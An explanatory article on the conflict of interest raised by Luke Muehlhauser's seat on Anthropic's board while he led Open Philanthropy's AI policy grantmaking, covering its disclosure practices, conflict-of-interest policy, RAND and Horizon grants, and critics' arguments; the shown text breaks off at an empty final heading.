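# Luke Muehlhauser's Anthropic Board Seat and Open Philanthropy's Handling of Conflicts of Interest

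## The board seat and the ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

In the early 2020s, the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser led work on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that recommends charitable grants. This work concerned the laws, standards and institutions that steer how companies build and release AI systems. During the same period, and until 2024, he sat on the board of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Rules for AI companies bind Anthropic directly, and people argued about whether one person should have held both posts.

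### The funder, the company and the job

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their philanthropy, Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes the organisation as closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out where money does the most good. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

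At Open Philanthropy, an employee called the grant investigator examines a possible grant and recommends for or against it. If Open Philanthropy accepts a recommendation to fund, a funder, usually Good Ventures, pays the grant. The investigator's judgement influences the decision but does not commit money on its own. Open Philanthropy's staff page lists Muehlhauser as the leader of its AI governance and policy grantmaking. It does not show who approved his team's recommendations or how often anyone rejected one.

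Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 as a research analyst, working on subjects ranging from forecasting to animal consciousness. He had previously been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly of OpenAI, founded Anthropic in May 2021 and became its chief executive and president, respectively.

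### What a director owes the company

A board of directors chooses a company's chief executive and oversees the senior managers who run the business day to day. In a 2023 account of its governance, Anthropic listed the ways company law ties directors to stockholders. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares.

Fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company. Care means, roughly, becoming informed before voting. Loyalty means that a director may not use the seat to serve anyone else, including the director's employer, at the company's expense.

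Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic says the law permits this balancing, but a commenter under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) pointed out that section 365 of the Delaware code requires it. The purpose has changed slightly. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate committed Anthropic to developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

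This form of company narrowed the gap between Muehlhauser's two jobs. On an ordinary board, a director who favoured a costly safety measure would have to show how it served the stockholders. At Anthropic he could also cite the public's interest. But Anthropic's directors must balance these interests on Anthropic's behalf, not according to Open Philanthropy's view of good policy. A director might believe in good faith that a proposed law would cripple a responsible developer and so damage the company's mission, while a grantmaker who believed the same law would make the world safer ought to fund its advocates.

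### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders did not think the legal form was enough, because it lets directors consider the public's interests but makes them accountable only to stockholders. To address this, they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains how the Trust works. The three helped design it as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which have almost no financial value but let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passes or the company raises more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though Anthropic picked the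 first five. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not published the required threshold, so outsiders could not judge how independent the Trust was.

The Trust's formal power has grown since. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. But under the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

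Little of this was in place when Anthropic's first outside investors bought their shares. Their 2021 documents provided for an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, but it was not due to elect a director until 2023.

### How Muehlhauser came to the board

No reliable public source gives the date Muehlhauser joined the board. He is unlikely to have joined before Anthropic's Series A funding round in 2021, because his seat belonged to that round's investors. He was a director by the summer of 2023, when Dylan Matthews profiled the company for Vox in an article that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Observations* (2023) quotes at length. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* (2024), which also reported Muehlhauser's departure, quotes Daniela Amodei thanking him for guidance during the company's "first phase of growth". This suggests he joined early but doesn't establish the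 year.

At that time, different groups of shareholders had the right to fill different seats. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Muehlhauser represented the Series A shareholders and Daniela Amodei the common shareholders. The other two directors were Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist who had led the Series C round. Politico also counted Muehlhauser as one of four directors in October 2023. He therefore had a quarter of the votes, while the two founding siblings together had half. He represented the Series A shareholders in the sense that they could elect him, but once on the board he owed the company the same duties as the other three directors.

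It is unknown who proposed Muehlhauser or how the Series A investors chose him. Stein-Perlman guessed in a comment thread, from a "weak impression", that Open Philanthropy itself had the right to fill the seat until the Trust took it over. If that is right, Open Philanthropy would have had its own place in Anthropic's governance, which is a much closer tie than one employee's outside appointment. But the published lists of Series A investors name Moskovitz and not Open Philanthropy, so any such right would have had to come through his shares or an agreement that is not public.

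The company's certificate of incorporation does not settle the point either. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) reports that the Trust was to control two of the five seats from July 2024 and three from November. Two groups of stockholders would elect the other two directors, but AI Lab Watch could not tell who belonged to those groups. The Series A investors' right to fill Muehlhauser's seat was due to pass to the Trust, which could then have kept him or chosen someone else.

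### Money, marriage and divided duty

A person has a conflict of interest when their other interests or duties could bias a professional decision, or could reasonably appear to. In October 2023 several people connected Open Philanthropy with Anthropic, and the possible source of bias differed from person to person. It could be a financial stake, a family tie, or a duty to two organisations.

Moskovitz had the financial stake. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists him among the participants in the company's $124 million Series A round in 2021, along with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but does not give the size of his investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, led the round. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". If he keeps that pledge, Anthropic's success will not make him richer, but it will mean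 more money for grants. Everyone whose programme depended on his giving, including Muehlhauser, therefore had a small share in an institutional interest in that success.

Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was its director of AI strategy in October 2023. He is married to Daniela Amodei, so Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board with a senior colleague's wife. Karnofsky is also a former roommate of Dario Amodei.

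The marriage also brought a financial interest. In comments on the EA Forum, Karnofsky confirmed that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic but declined to say how much. She had pledged to donate 80% of the equity, though the pledge was not legally binding. Karnofsky wrote that he regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings if he was unsure whether the other person knew. He also thought the conflict might keep him from working on AI safety standards at all. But Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 and was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.

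The sources report no family tie for Muehlhauser, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that Muehlhauser "holds no financial interest" in Anthropic. The statement comes from his employer rather than a filing, but it is a specific denial that many directors could not make. Muehlhauser did, however, work for Open Philanthropy while owing a fiduciary duty to Anthropic.

| Person | Position in October 2023 | Financial stake | Family tie | Duty to both organisations |
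|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser | Led AI policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy; Anthropic director | None, according to Open Philanthropy | None reported | Yes |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Open Philanthropy's main funder; Anthropic investor | Yes, with returns pledged to philanthropy | None reported | No; not an Anthropic director |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy | Through his wife's equity | Married to Anthropic's president | No; no reported post at Anthropic |
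| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president and a director | Yes, with 80% pledged informally | Married to Karnofsky | No; no reported post at Open Philanthropy |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An investor can sell shares or give them away. A conflict that arises from a marriage has to be managed by disclosing it and keeping the spouse out of certain decisions. A divided duty lasts as long as the person holds both posts, however little money is involved.

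Jason Matheny's case shows that people close to Anthropic took this last kind seriously. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises governments, and was one of the Trust's first five members. RAND described him as a "financially disinterested trustee". Even so, he left the Trust in December 2023 to preempt possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an explanation Anthropic later published, which commenters quote under Stein-Perlman's post.

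### A conflict without a grant to Anthropic

Anthropic was not Muehlhauser's grantee, although the obvious worry about a grantmaker on an outside board is that he will send the organisation money. Open Philanthropy had funded an AI company before, giving OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky once sat on OpenAI's board. The grants in Muehlhauser's field, however, went to groups that help write the rules for AI companies, or that train and advise the people who do.

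Politico reported that in 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Politico does not say which of these grants Muehlhauser recommended, though his role makes it likely that he was involved. The first Georgetown grant came two years before Anthropic existed, so no duty to the company can have affected it. He may already have been a director of Anthropic when Open Philanthropy made the Horizon and RAND grants.

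Suppose a think tank had asked Muehlhauser for money to draft a law requiring a government licence to build the most advanced AI models, an idea that senators were discussing in 2023. As a grantmaker, he would have had to ask whether the law would make a catastrophe less likely. As a director, he also had to care how it would affect Anthropic. A licence might burden the company with costs, as Levine argued, or protect it from smaller competitors, as critics of licensing expected. Either effect is enough for a conflict, because it gives a director a reason to care about the outcome that is unrelated to the proposal's quality. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had also said publicly in June 2023 that he opposed licensing regimes, so a grant to the law's supporters would have set Muehlhauser's employer against Clark's public position.

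Confidential information makes this harder, because directors see unpublished plans that they have to keep private. A director who knew that a much more capable model was a few months away would know something about how urgent a new rule was. He could not share that with colleagues who were weighing a grant, and he would find it hard to ignore.

Recusal, or withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict of interest, is easiest when the conflict affects few decisions. A proposed grant to Anthropic would have been easy to hand to a colleague. But much of the programme that Muehlhauser led concerned rules for leading AI companies, and withdrawing from every grant related to them would have meant giving up a large part of his job.

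## Open Philanthropy's case for managing conflicts internally

Open Philanthropy accepted some conflicts of interest because it wanted grant investigators with long experience in their fields, and such people sometimes know the applicants. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* argued that turning down every grant with a personal connection would mean passing over "some of our best chances at impact".

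The case for managing conflicts internally is strongest in a small field. If only a few dozen people work on a subject, a funder that refuses to back anyone its staff know can choose only among strangers. An investigator who has worked with an applicant may also know things the proposal leaves out, such as whether the applicant finishes projects. But an investigator who likes the applicant may judge the proposal too kindly.

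Open Philanthropy dealt with this risk through internal relationship disclosures. Investigators had to tell the people who approve grants about any tie that might be relevant, and the organisation encouraged them to disclose doubtful cases too. The approvers took these ties into account when deciding. This works if the approvers can correct for a bias they know about and do not share it. The second condition may not have held for Anthropic, because Moskovitz and Karnofsky had their own ties to the company. It is unclear whether either man had a say in Muehlhauser's grants.

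### The end of routine public disclosure

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy also published relationship disclosures in its grant write-ups. It then generally stopped, and it removed most of the old ones from its website. At least one outsider noticed at the time. Naik's *Open Philanthropy Project* lists a Facebook post about the change dated 30 August 2017.

Open Philanthropy removed most of its disclosures because its view of what information was important to share had changed, and because it thought some of them intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few where people had already discussed the disclosed tie in public, or where readers needed the disclosure to understand the basic case for a grant. It could still publish new ones when they would help other donors learn from its work.

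The privacy concern is reasonable for friendships and romances. A disclosure can make public that two people are dating or share a house, and an employee of a small charity may not have agreed to that. The concern is much weaker for a company directorship because it is a professional post, and journalists were naming Muehlhauser as an Anthropic director by 2023. Someone could accept the privacy argument and still expect Open Philanthropy to mention the seat next to the grants it might affect.

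### What the OpenAI disclosure contained

One disclosure that remained online concerns the $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. Under the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

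In its two-sentence disclosure, Open Philanthropy reported that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and its rival DeepMind the two organisations best suited to this kind of involvement, a judgement based "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It also consulted technical advisers about the grant itself, though it did not name them. Readers learn only from the disclosure that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also counted the existing informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage because they would help the organisations communicate, so the ties were part of the case for the grant as well as a possible source of bias.

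Open Philanthropy did not explain how it had handled the ties. It did not name the grant investigator or say whether Karnofsky and the two advisers had recused themselves from any part of the decision. An EA Forum commenter saw no sign in the write-up that they had. That is a fair reading, but the write-up describes the process in only one short paragraph, and the omission does not show that they took part in the decision.

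### How the conflict policy works

Once the approvers know about a tie, a separate conflict of interest policy governs what happens next. For years, outsiders could not read that policy. Kaufman (2023), in *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, pointed out that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations published their conflict of interest policies, while Open Philanthropy published only its relationship disclosure policy. He argued that publishing the policies lets people worried about a situation check which rules should have applied.

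On 28 April 2024, Aaron Gertler replied on Open Philanthropy's behalf under Kaufman's post, saying that the organization had published a summary of its policy. The full policy remains internal. The summary's exact publication date is unclear, but Gertler's reply came at least a year after Muehlhauser joined Anthropic's board.

In the summary, as it stood in 2025, Open Philanthropy described the following process for grants:

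1. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, former employers, and mentors or mentees, plus any other interest that might matter.
2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year, and preferably whenever a new conflict arises.
3. The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leadership and, where appropriate, the investigator. It then draws up a second list of "material conflicts", meaning those that require the investigator to do something.
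4. The legal team sets the remedy. The mildest is telling the other approvers about the conflict. A stronger one is having an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is recusal.
5. When an investigation or a renewal begins, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

The choice of remedy depends on the intensity of the conflict, the risk of real or apparent bias, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The last factor is practical but awkward, because the harder an investigator is to replace, the stronger the case for leaving them on the grant, and the head of a programme is often the hardest to replace.

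Before Open Philanthropy published the summary, an EA Forum commenter had complained that, unlike some other foundations, it did not make employees with conflicts withdraw from the relevant decisions. The commenter was relying on the relationship disclosure policy, which does not include recusal. The summary partly addresses the complaint, since the legal team can require recusal. But recusal is one of several options, the summary lists no type of conflict that always leads to it, and outsiders cannot tell how often the lawyers choose it. Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities made a related point under Kaufman's post. He expected the real value to come from detecting conflicts and enforcing the rules, not from having a written policy.

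### "Private interests" and a duty to someone else

Open Philanthropy defined a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between a person's "private interests" and their official responsibilities. It said its conflict of interest policy was meant for situations where gain for an employee, a relative or another close relation could improperly influence a decision or make it look unfair.

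Muehlhauser's position fits this definition poorly. In a footnote to *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a blog post on Open Philanthropy's site, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that he had no shares in Anthropic and received no pay from it. His conflict came from his duty to the company, which is not a private interest in the ordinary sense. Kaufman's description of the problem covers this conflict more clearly, because it includes outside relationships that lead to "duties, interests, or desires" at odds with what is best for an employer.

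There are still good reasons to think the policy applied. It covers perceived conflicts, and Open Philanthropy told staff to err on the side of disclosure and to bring any other potential conflict to the legal team. A director may also have private reasons to want a company to do well, such as reputation or loyalty to the other directors. In one of the summary's examples, an employee is a director of a firm that sells services to Open Philanthropy. The concern there is that Open Philanthropy's money will go to the firm, but a rule that helps or hurts Anthropic can create a conflict without any payment between the two organisations.

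The summary also barely covers the confidential information that a director receives. Open Philanthropy barred staff from trading on important unpublished information about companies, but the summary has no rule for an investigator who has such information while evaluating a grant.

The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, keeps the phrase "private interests" but drops the examples, including the one about a company board. It no longer refers to a list of material conflicts. The legal team now "recommends mitigation measures", which can still include requiring an investigator to withdraw, although the wording sounds softer.

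The most relevant change is a new section on nonprofit boards. Coefficient Giving generally discourages staff from joining them, especially the boards of grantees, because a board member's confidentiality obligations and "duty of loyalty" can conflict with their work at Coefficient Giving. It suggests that staff attend as board observers or give detailed feedback instead. The section covers only nonprofits, but the reasoning applies just as well to company directors, who also have duties of loyalty and confidentiality. Coefficient Giving does not explain there why it added the section or why it left companies out.

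### A hypothetical grant

In a hypothetical case set in 2023, an advocacy group asks Muehlhauser for $1 million to campaign for a law requiring outside auditors to test the most capable AI models before release. The example assumes that the process in the later summary already applies. Anthropic would have to cooperate with the audits and perhaps delay a product. As a grantmaker, Muehlhauser might well like the proposal, since his 12 policy ideas included mandatory testing, some of it by an independent auditor.

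Muehlhauser would first have had to decide whether to list the Anthropic seat among his ties. Unpaid directorships are not a named category, but the catch-all for other interests and the advice to err on the side of disclosure both suggest listing it. The lawyers would then have had to notice that the grant affected Anthropic, even though Anthropic was not the applicant. That takes some knowledge of AI policy, and Muehlhauser was among the people at Open Philanthropy who knew the most about it.

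If the lawyers judged the conflict material, telling the approvers would have been easy. An independent review would have been harder, because Muehlhauser led the programme and a colleague reviewing the proposal might have reported to him. Open Philanthropy recognised a similar problem in its examples, which include an employee who supervises the investigator of a grant to a friend. Recusal would probably have meant giving the decision to someone senior to Muehlhauser or outside the team. It is unclear from the summary which remedy the lawyers should have picked.

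If the grant had gone ahead, an outsider would probably have seen a web page with the group's name, the amount, the date and a short description. The page might also have named the person who recommended the grant. The list of ties, the legal review and the remedy would have stayed internal. If the page had named a colleague or nobody, the outsider could not have told whether Muehlhauser had withdrawn or had never worked on the grant.

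A rejection would have been even harder to examine, since rejected proposals have no grant page. This is a serious limitation because, if a seat on Anthropic's board made someone less willing to fund strict rules for AI companies, most of the evidence would be in the proposals that person turned down.

### What Open Philanthropy disclosed about the seat

Open Philanthropy's pages on three grants to RAND follow the same pattern, naming Muehlhauser as the person who recommended each grant without mentioning his seat on Anthropic's board. He recommended $5.5 million in April 2023, $10.5 million that October, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and $2.5 million in 2024, according to *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. All three grants supported training in technology policy and a research fund to inform policymakers. The October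 grant also supported RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies.

RAND's president, Matheny, who could spend the October gift at his discretion, also had a tie to Anthropic. He was still a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so an Anthropic director had recommended a gift that an Anthropic trustee would control. Open Philanthropy mentioned neither man's role at Anthropic. There is no evidence that these roles influenced the gift, and its purposes were much broader than a campaign for a particular law. Still, the roles would have been relevant to a reader assessing the grant.

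Open Philanthropy listed Muehlhauser as the grant investigator for a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance, but included no relationship disclosure. It updated the amount in March 2022, and it is unclear whether he had joined Anthropic's board by then. For a later grant of about $2.7 million to expand the same research, Open Philanthropy did not name an investigator. It made other AI governance grants between 2021 and 2024, and a disclosure could appear on one of those pages. Open Philanthropy also left the Anthropic seat out of Muehlhauser's staff biography.

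Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default, so it could have left the board seat off these pages whatever its lawyers had decided. The omissions therefore don't show how it handled the conflict. Muehlhauser recommended the RAND gifts, but it is unknown whether the lawyers considered his seat relevant to those gifts, whether they asked someone else to review his work, or whether he withdrew from any other grant.

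Muehlhauser disclosed the unpaid seat himself in a footnote to a post dated 17 April 2023, which puts him on the board a little earlier than the press coverage does. He wrote that the opinions in the post were his own and not Open Philanthropy's or Anthropic's. He supported requiring a licence to develop the most advanced models, imposing strict security rules on them, and clarifying developers' liability for harm. All of these would have applied to Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark spoke out against licensing two months later. Being a director evidently did not stop Muehlhauser from backing such rules in public, although a blog post is weak evidence of how he judged grant proposals. Readers of the RAND pages would have had to find the footnote separately to learn that he was a director.

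## The critics' case that the ties compromised AI policy funding

The most detailed criticism of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants appeared in October 2023, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article described a network of congressional fellows, think tanks and federal staff who were funded by Open Philanthropy and worried about AI catastrophes. Critics quoted in the article feared that this focus would draw attention away from present harms and help the companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

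Politico listed Muehlhauser's board seat among those ties, along with Moskovitz's investment and Karnofsky's marriage. It cited the seat as evidence of closeness but did not identify a grant that the seat had influenced.

Politico reported that, besides its AI grants to RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity research. Politico also reported a $5.2 million grant in late 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that later organised a public letter about the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had received several Open Philanthropy grants, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre.

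RAND's spokesperson said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET's said the centre had complete discretion over its research. Those assurances cover what happens after a grant is made, but a funder can also shape a debate by choosing whom to fund, without asking anyone to change a conclusion.

### The Horizon fellows

Horizon's fellows worked for the three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, though some of the fellows handled biosecurity instead. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries, so the dispute was about ethics rather than legality.

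Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests or draft laws that might benefit their backers. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

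The answer about screening is not fully convincing. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to applicants who shared its concern with global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it welcomed ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The document suggests that the programme at first had some preference for people interested in its funder's main concern, though such an interest is very different from loyalty to Anthropic.

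Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows. Horizon's arrangement is therefore ordinary, though it could still do harm. Zwetsloot's better argument was that government offices need their own technical staff to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them. Stretton's rule would take some of those staff off the subjects they know best.

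David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted only "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy fellows through a separate foundation. Levine stressed that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy, though Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. He would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the initial grant, saying the number was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

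Disclosure would have let the fellows keep working. Horizon already disclosed some information by listing fellows and their placements on its website, but anyone judging the possible conflict would still have had to connect the fellow to Horizon, Horizon to Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

### Would licensing have helped Anthropic?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the ones already ahead. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain because they build less dangerous systems and would not need a licence.

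Raji and Levine had different competitors in mind. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year and applies only to very large models. A start-up that builds small models pays nothing and gains a little on Anthropic, as Levine said. A challenger with $100 million to spend on a very large model must spend a fifth of its budget on the licence, while a leading company with $5 billion spends only 0.4%. The challenger may give up, as Raji feared, so a licence can protect the leaders from their closest competitors even though the leaders also pay for it.

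Whether Anthropic would have gained on balance depends on the cost of the licence, the size at which it applies, and how many challengers it deters. Neither side gave Politico figures for any of these. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition makes it harder to describe licensing as Anthropic's agenda, although a company can profit from a rule it argued against.

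Raji also objected that attention to catastrophic risks would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, added that Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at the same time. That is true, but Venkatasubramanian's point was about Congress, and it would hold even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had ties to an AI company.

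### Money as a motive

The critics combine three claims that need different evidence: that money motivated the grants, that loyalty or a shared outlook shaped them, and that the public could not check either claim.

The evidence for a money motive is weak. Levine had denied that Muehlhauser had any financial interest, and Moskovitz had pledged his returns to philanthropy. Moskovitz also told Politico that he invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to nonprofits, to address "safety and security issues" around powerful AI. These statements come from the people under criticism, but the dates support them. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so Moskovitz's stake cannot explain why it chose to fund that work. The stake could still have affected which policies Open Philanthropy later preferred.

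A different financial worry has grown since Muehlhauser left the board. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Coefficient Giving was courting large donors, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* called it "a favorite of Anthropic executives". The technology news site TNW argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the market value of AI companies.

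This gives a grantmaker a reason to avoid offending Anthropic even if none of its staff own Anthropic shares. One commenter within the effective altruism movement described how people might go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly, or tilt policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. The concern is reasonable for Coefficient Giving today, but it applies much less to the grants Muehlhauser recommended in 2023, when such donations were smaller and more distant.

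### Loyalty and a shared outlook

Loyalty is a more plausible source of bias but harder to test. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic drew on the same circle of people, who mostly agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. People continued to move between the two organizations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, announced a job helping to design Claude's character.

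It is hard to tell from the grants whether loyalty to Anthropic influenced them, because a shared outlook would have led to much the same grants. A grantmaker who feared AI catastrophes and had never met anyone from Anthropic might also have funded RAND, CSET and Horizon. More informative cases would be those in which Anthropic wanted something that a person worried about catastrophe might not have wanted.

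In November 2024, after leaving Anthropic's board, Muehlhauser posted a note to correct what he considered misconceptions about his team's grants. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies in their official communications. He also wrote that organisations his team had directed money to regularly backed policies that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose, and some they tended to support. He himself thought the companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and took inadequate precautions.

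Muehlhauser later added a list of examples that a colleague had collected, and called it a convenience sample. Most were posts by individuals on the social network X, which are weaker support than official communications would have been. One link led to a critique of Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models. After a commenter questioned the list, he acknowledged that two of the writers on it worked for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had not funded. The list shows that taking Open Philanthropy's money did not stop people from criticising AI companies, but it offers little evidence about policies the companies opposed.

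RAND is a better example. In April 2023, the month of its $5.5 million grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent allies a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff, though he stressed that it was not a RAND report. Matheny, RAND's president, later recommended licensing to a House committee and in the Washington Post. Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June, yet Muehlhauser recommended another $10.5 million for RAND that October. This makes it less likely that he was using grants to protect Anthropic's positions.

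The RAND grant is limited evidence. Clark was only one of Anthropic's co-founders, and the company declined to comment on the record when Politico asked about its policy goals. The grant also had much broader purposes than licensing, and Matheny was himself an Anthropic trustee.

Two other grantees are weaker evidence than they seem. Scharre came to advocate licensing, but he received his grant in 2020, before Anthropic existed. The Center for AI Safety received its $5.2 million grant in 2022 and attacked Anthropic in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Open Philanthropy could not have known when it made the grant that the center would later oppose Anthropic, though the attack does count against the idea that a grant secures lasting loyalty.

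A more recent disagreement would better test whether Coefficient Giving tolerates direct opposition to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic that would override many state laws, and judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". New grants from Coefficient Giving to groups fighting the override would be evidence of that tolerance.

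Critics point to PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Transformer reported that its executive director, Holly Elmore, said Coefficient Giving did not fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Muehlhauser had written in 2024 that outsiders' guesses about why his team declined to fund someone were mostly wrong, and that the team often turned down good work because another funder was a better fit. He also wrote that most of the team's AI money went to training people and basic research, with less going to advocacy for specific measures.

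That preference could explain the decision without any favour to Anthropic. But funding research and training instead of campaigns also suits the companies that campaigners want to stop. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the rejected proposals and the reasons for each decision. Several grants to Anthropic's opponents would make a blanket bias unlikely, but would not show that Open Philanthropy treated every borderline proposal fairly.

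### Few other funders

In his note, Muehlhauser addressed organisations that might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's or Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies. He wrote that his colleagues also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the previous year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on global catastrophic risks. A commenter recalled that the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest.

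Referring grants to other funders only works if those funders have enough money and are willing to spend it. Another commenter estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The commenter argued that outside donors turned down most of the grants referred to them, so a group that Good Ventures would not fund usually went without funding. Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was untrue, "including specifically for my team".

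The commenter defended the estimate by noting that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. For its share to fall below 95%, other donors would have to give more than about $32 million a year because of Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought one large joint project accounted for roughly $10 million a year of other donors' giving, so it would take about three such projects. This method excludes money the other donors would have given anyway, which makes Good Ventures' share larger.

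The $600 million covered every cause, including global health. The commenter conceded that the share might be substantially lower for AI governance and admitted knowing less about that area. Muehlhauser did not give a figure in the exchange. Both sides therefore allowed that AI policy groups had more alternatives than the 95% suggests, but nobody established how many. In October 2025, according to Transformer, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and urged other funders to correct its blind spots.

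### What outsiders could check

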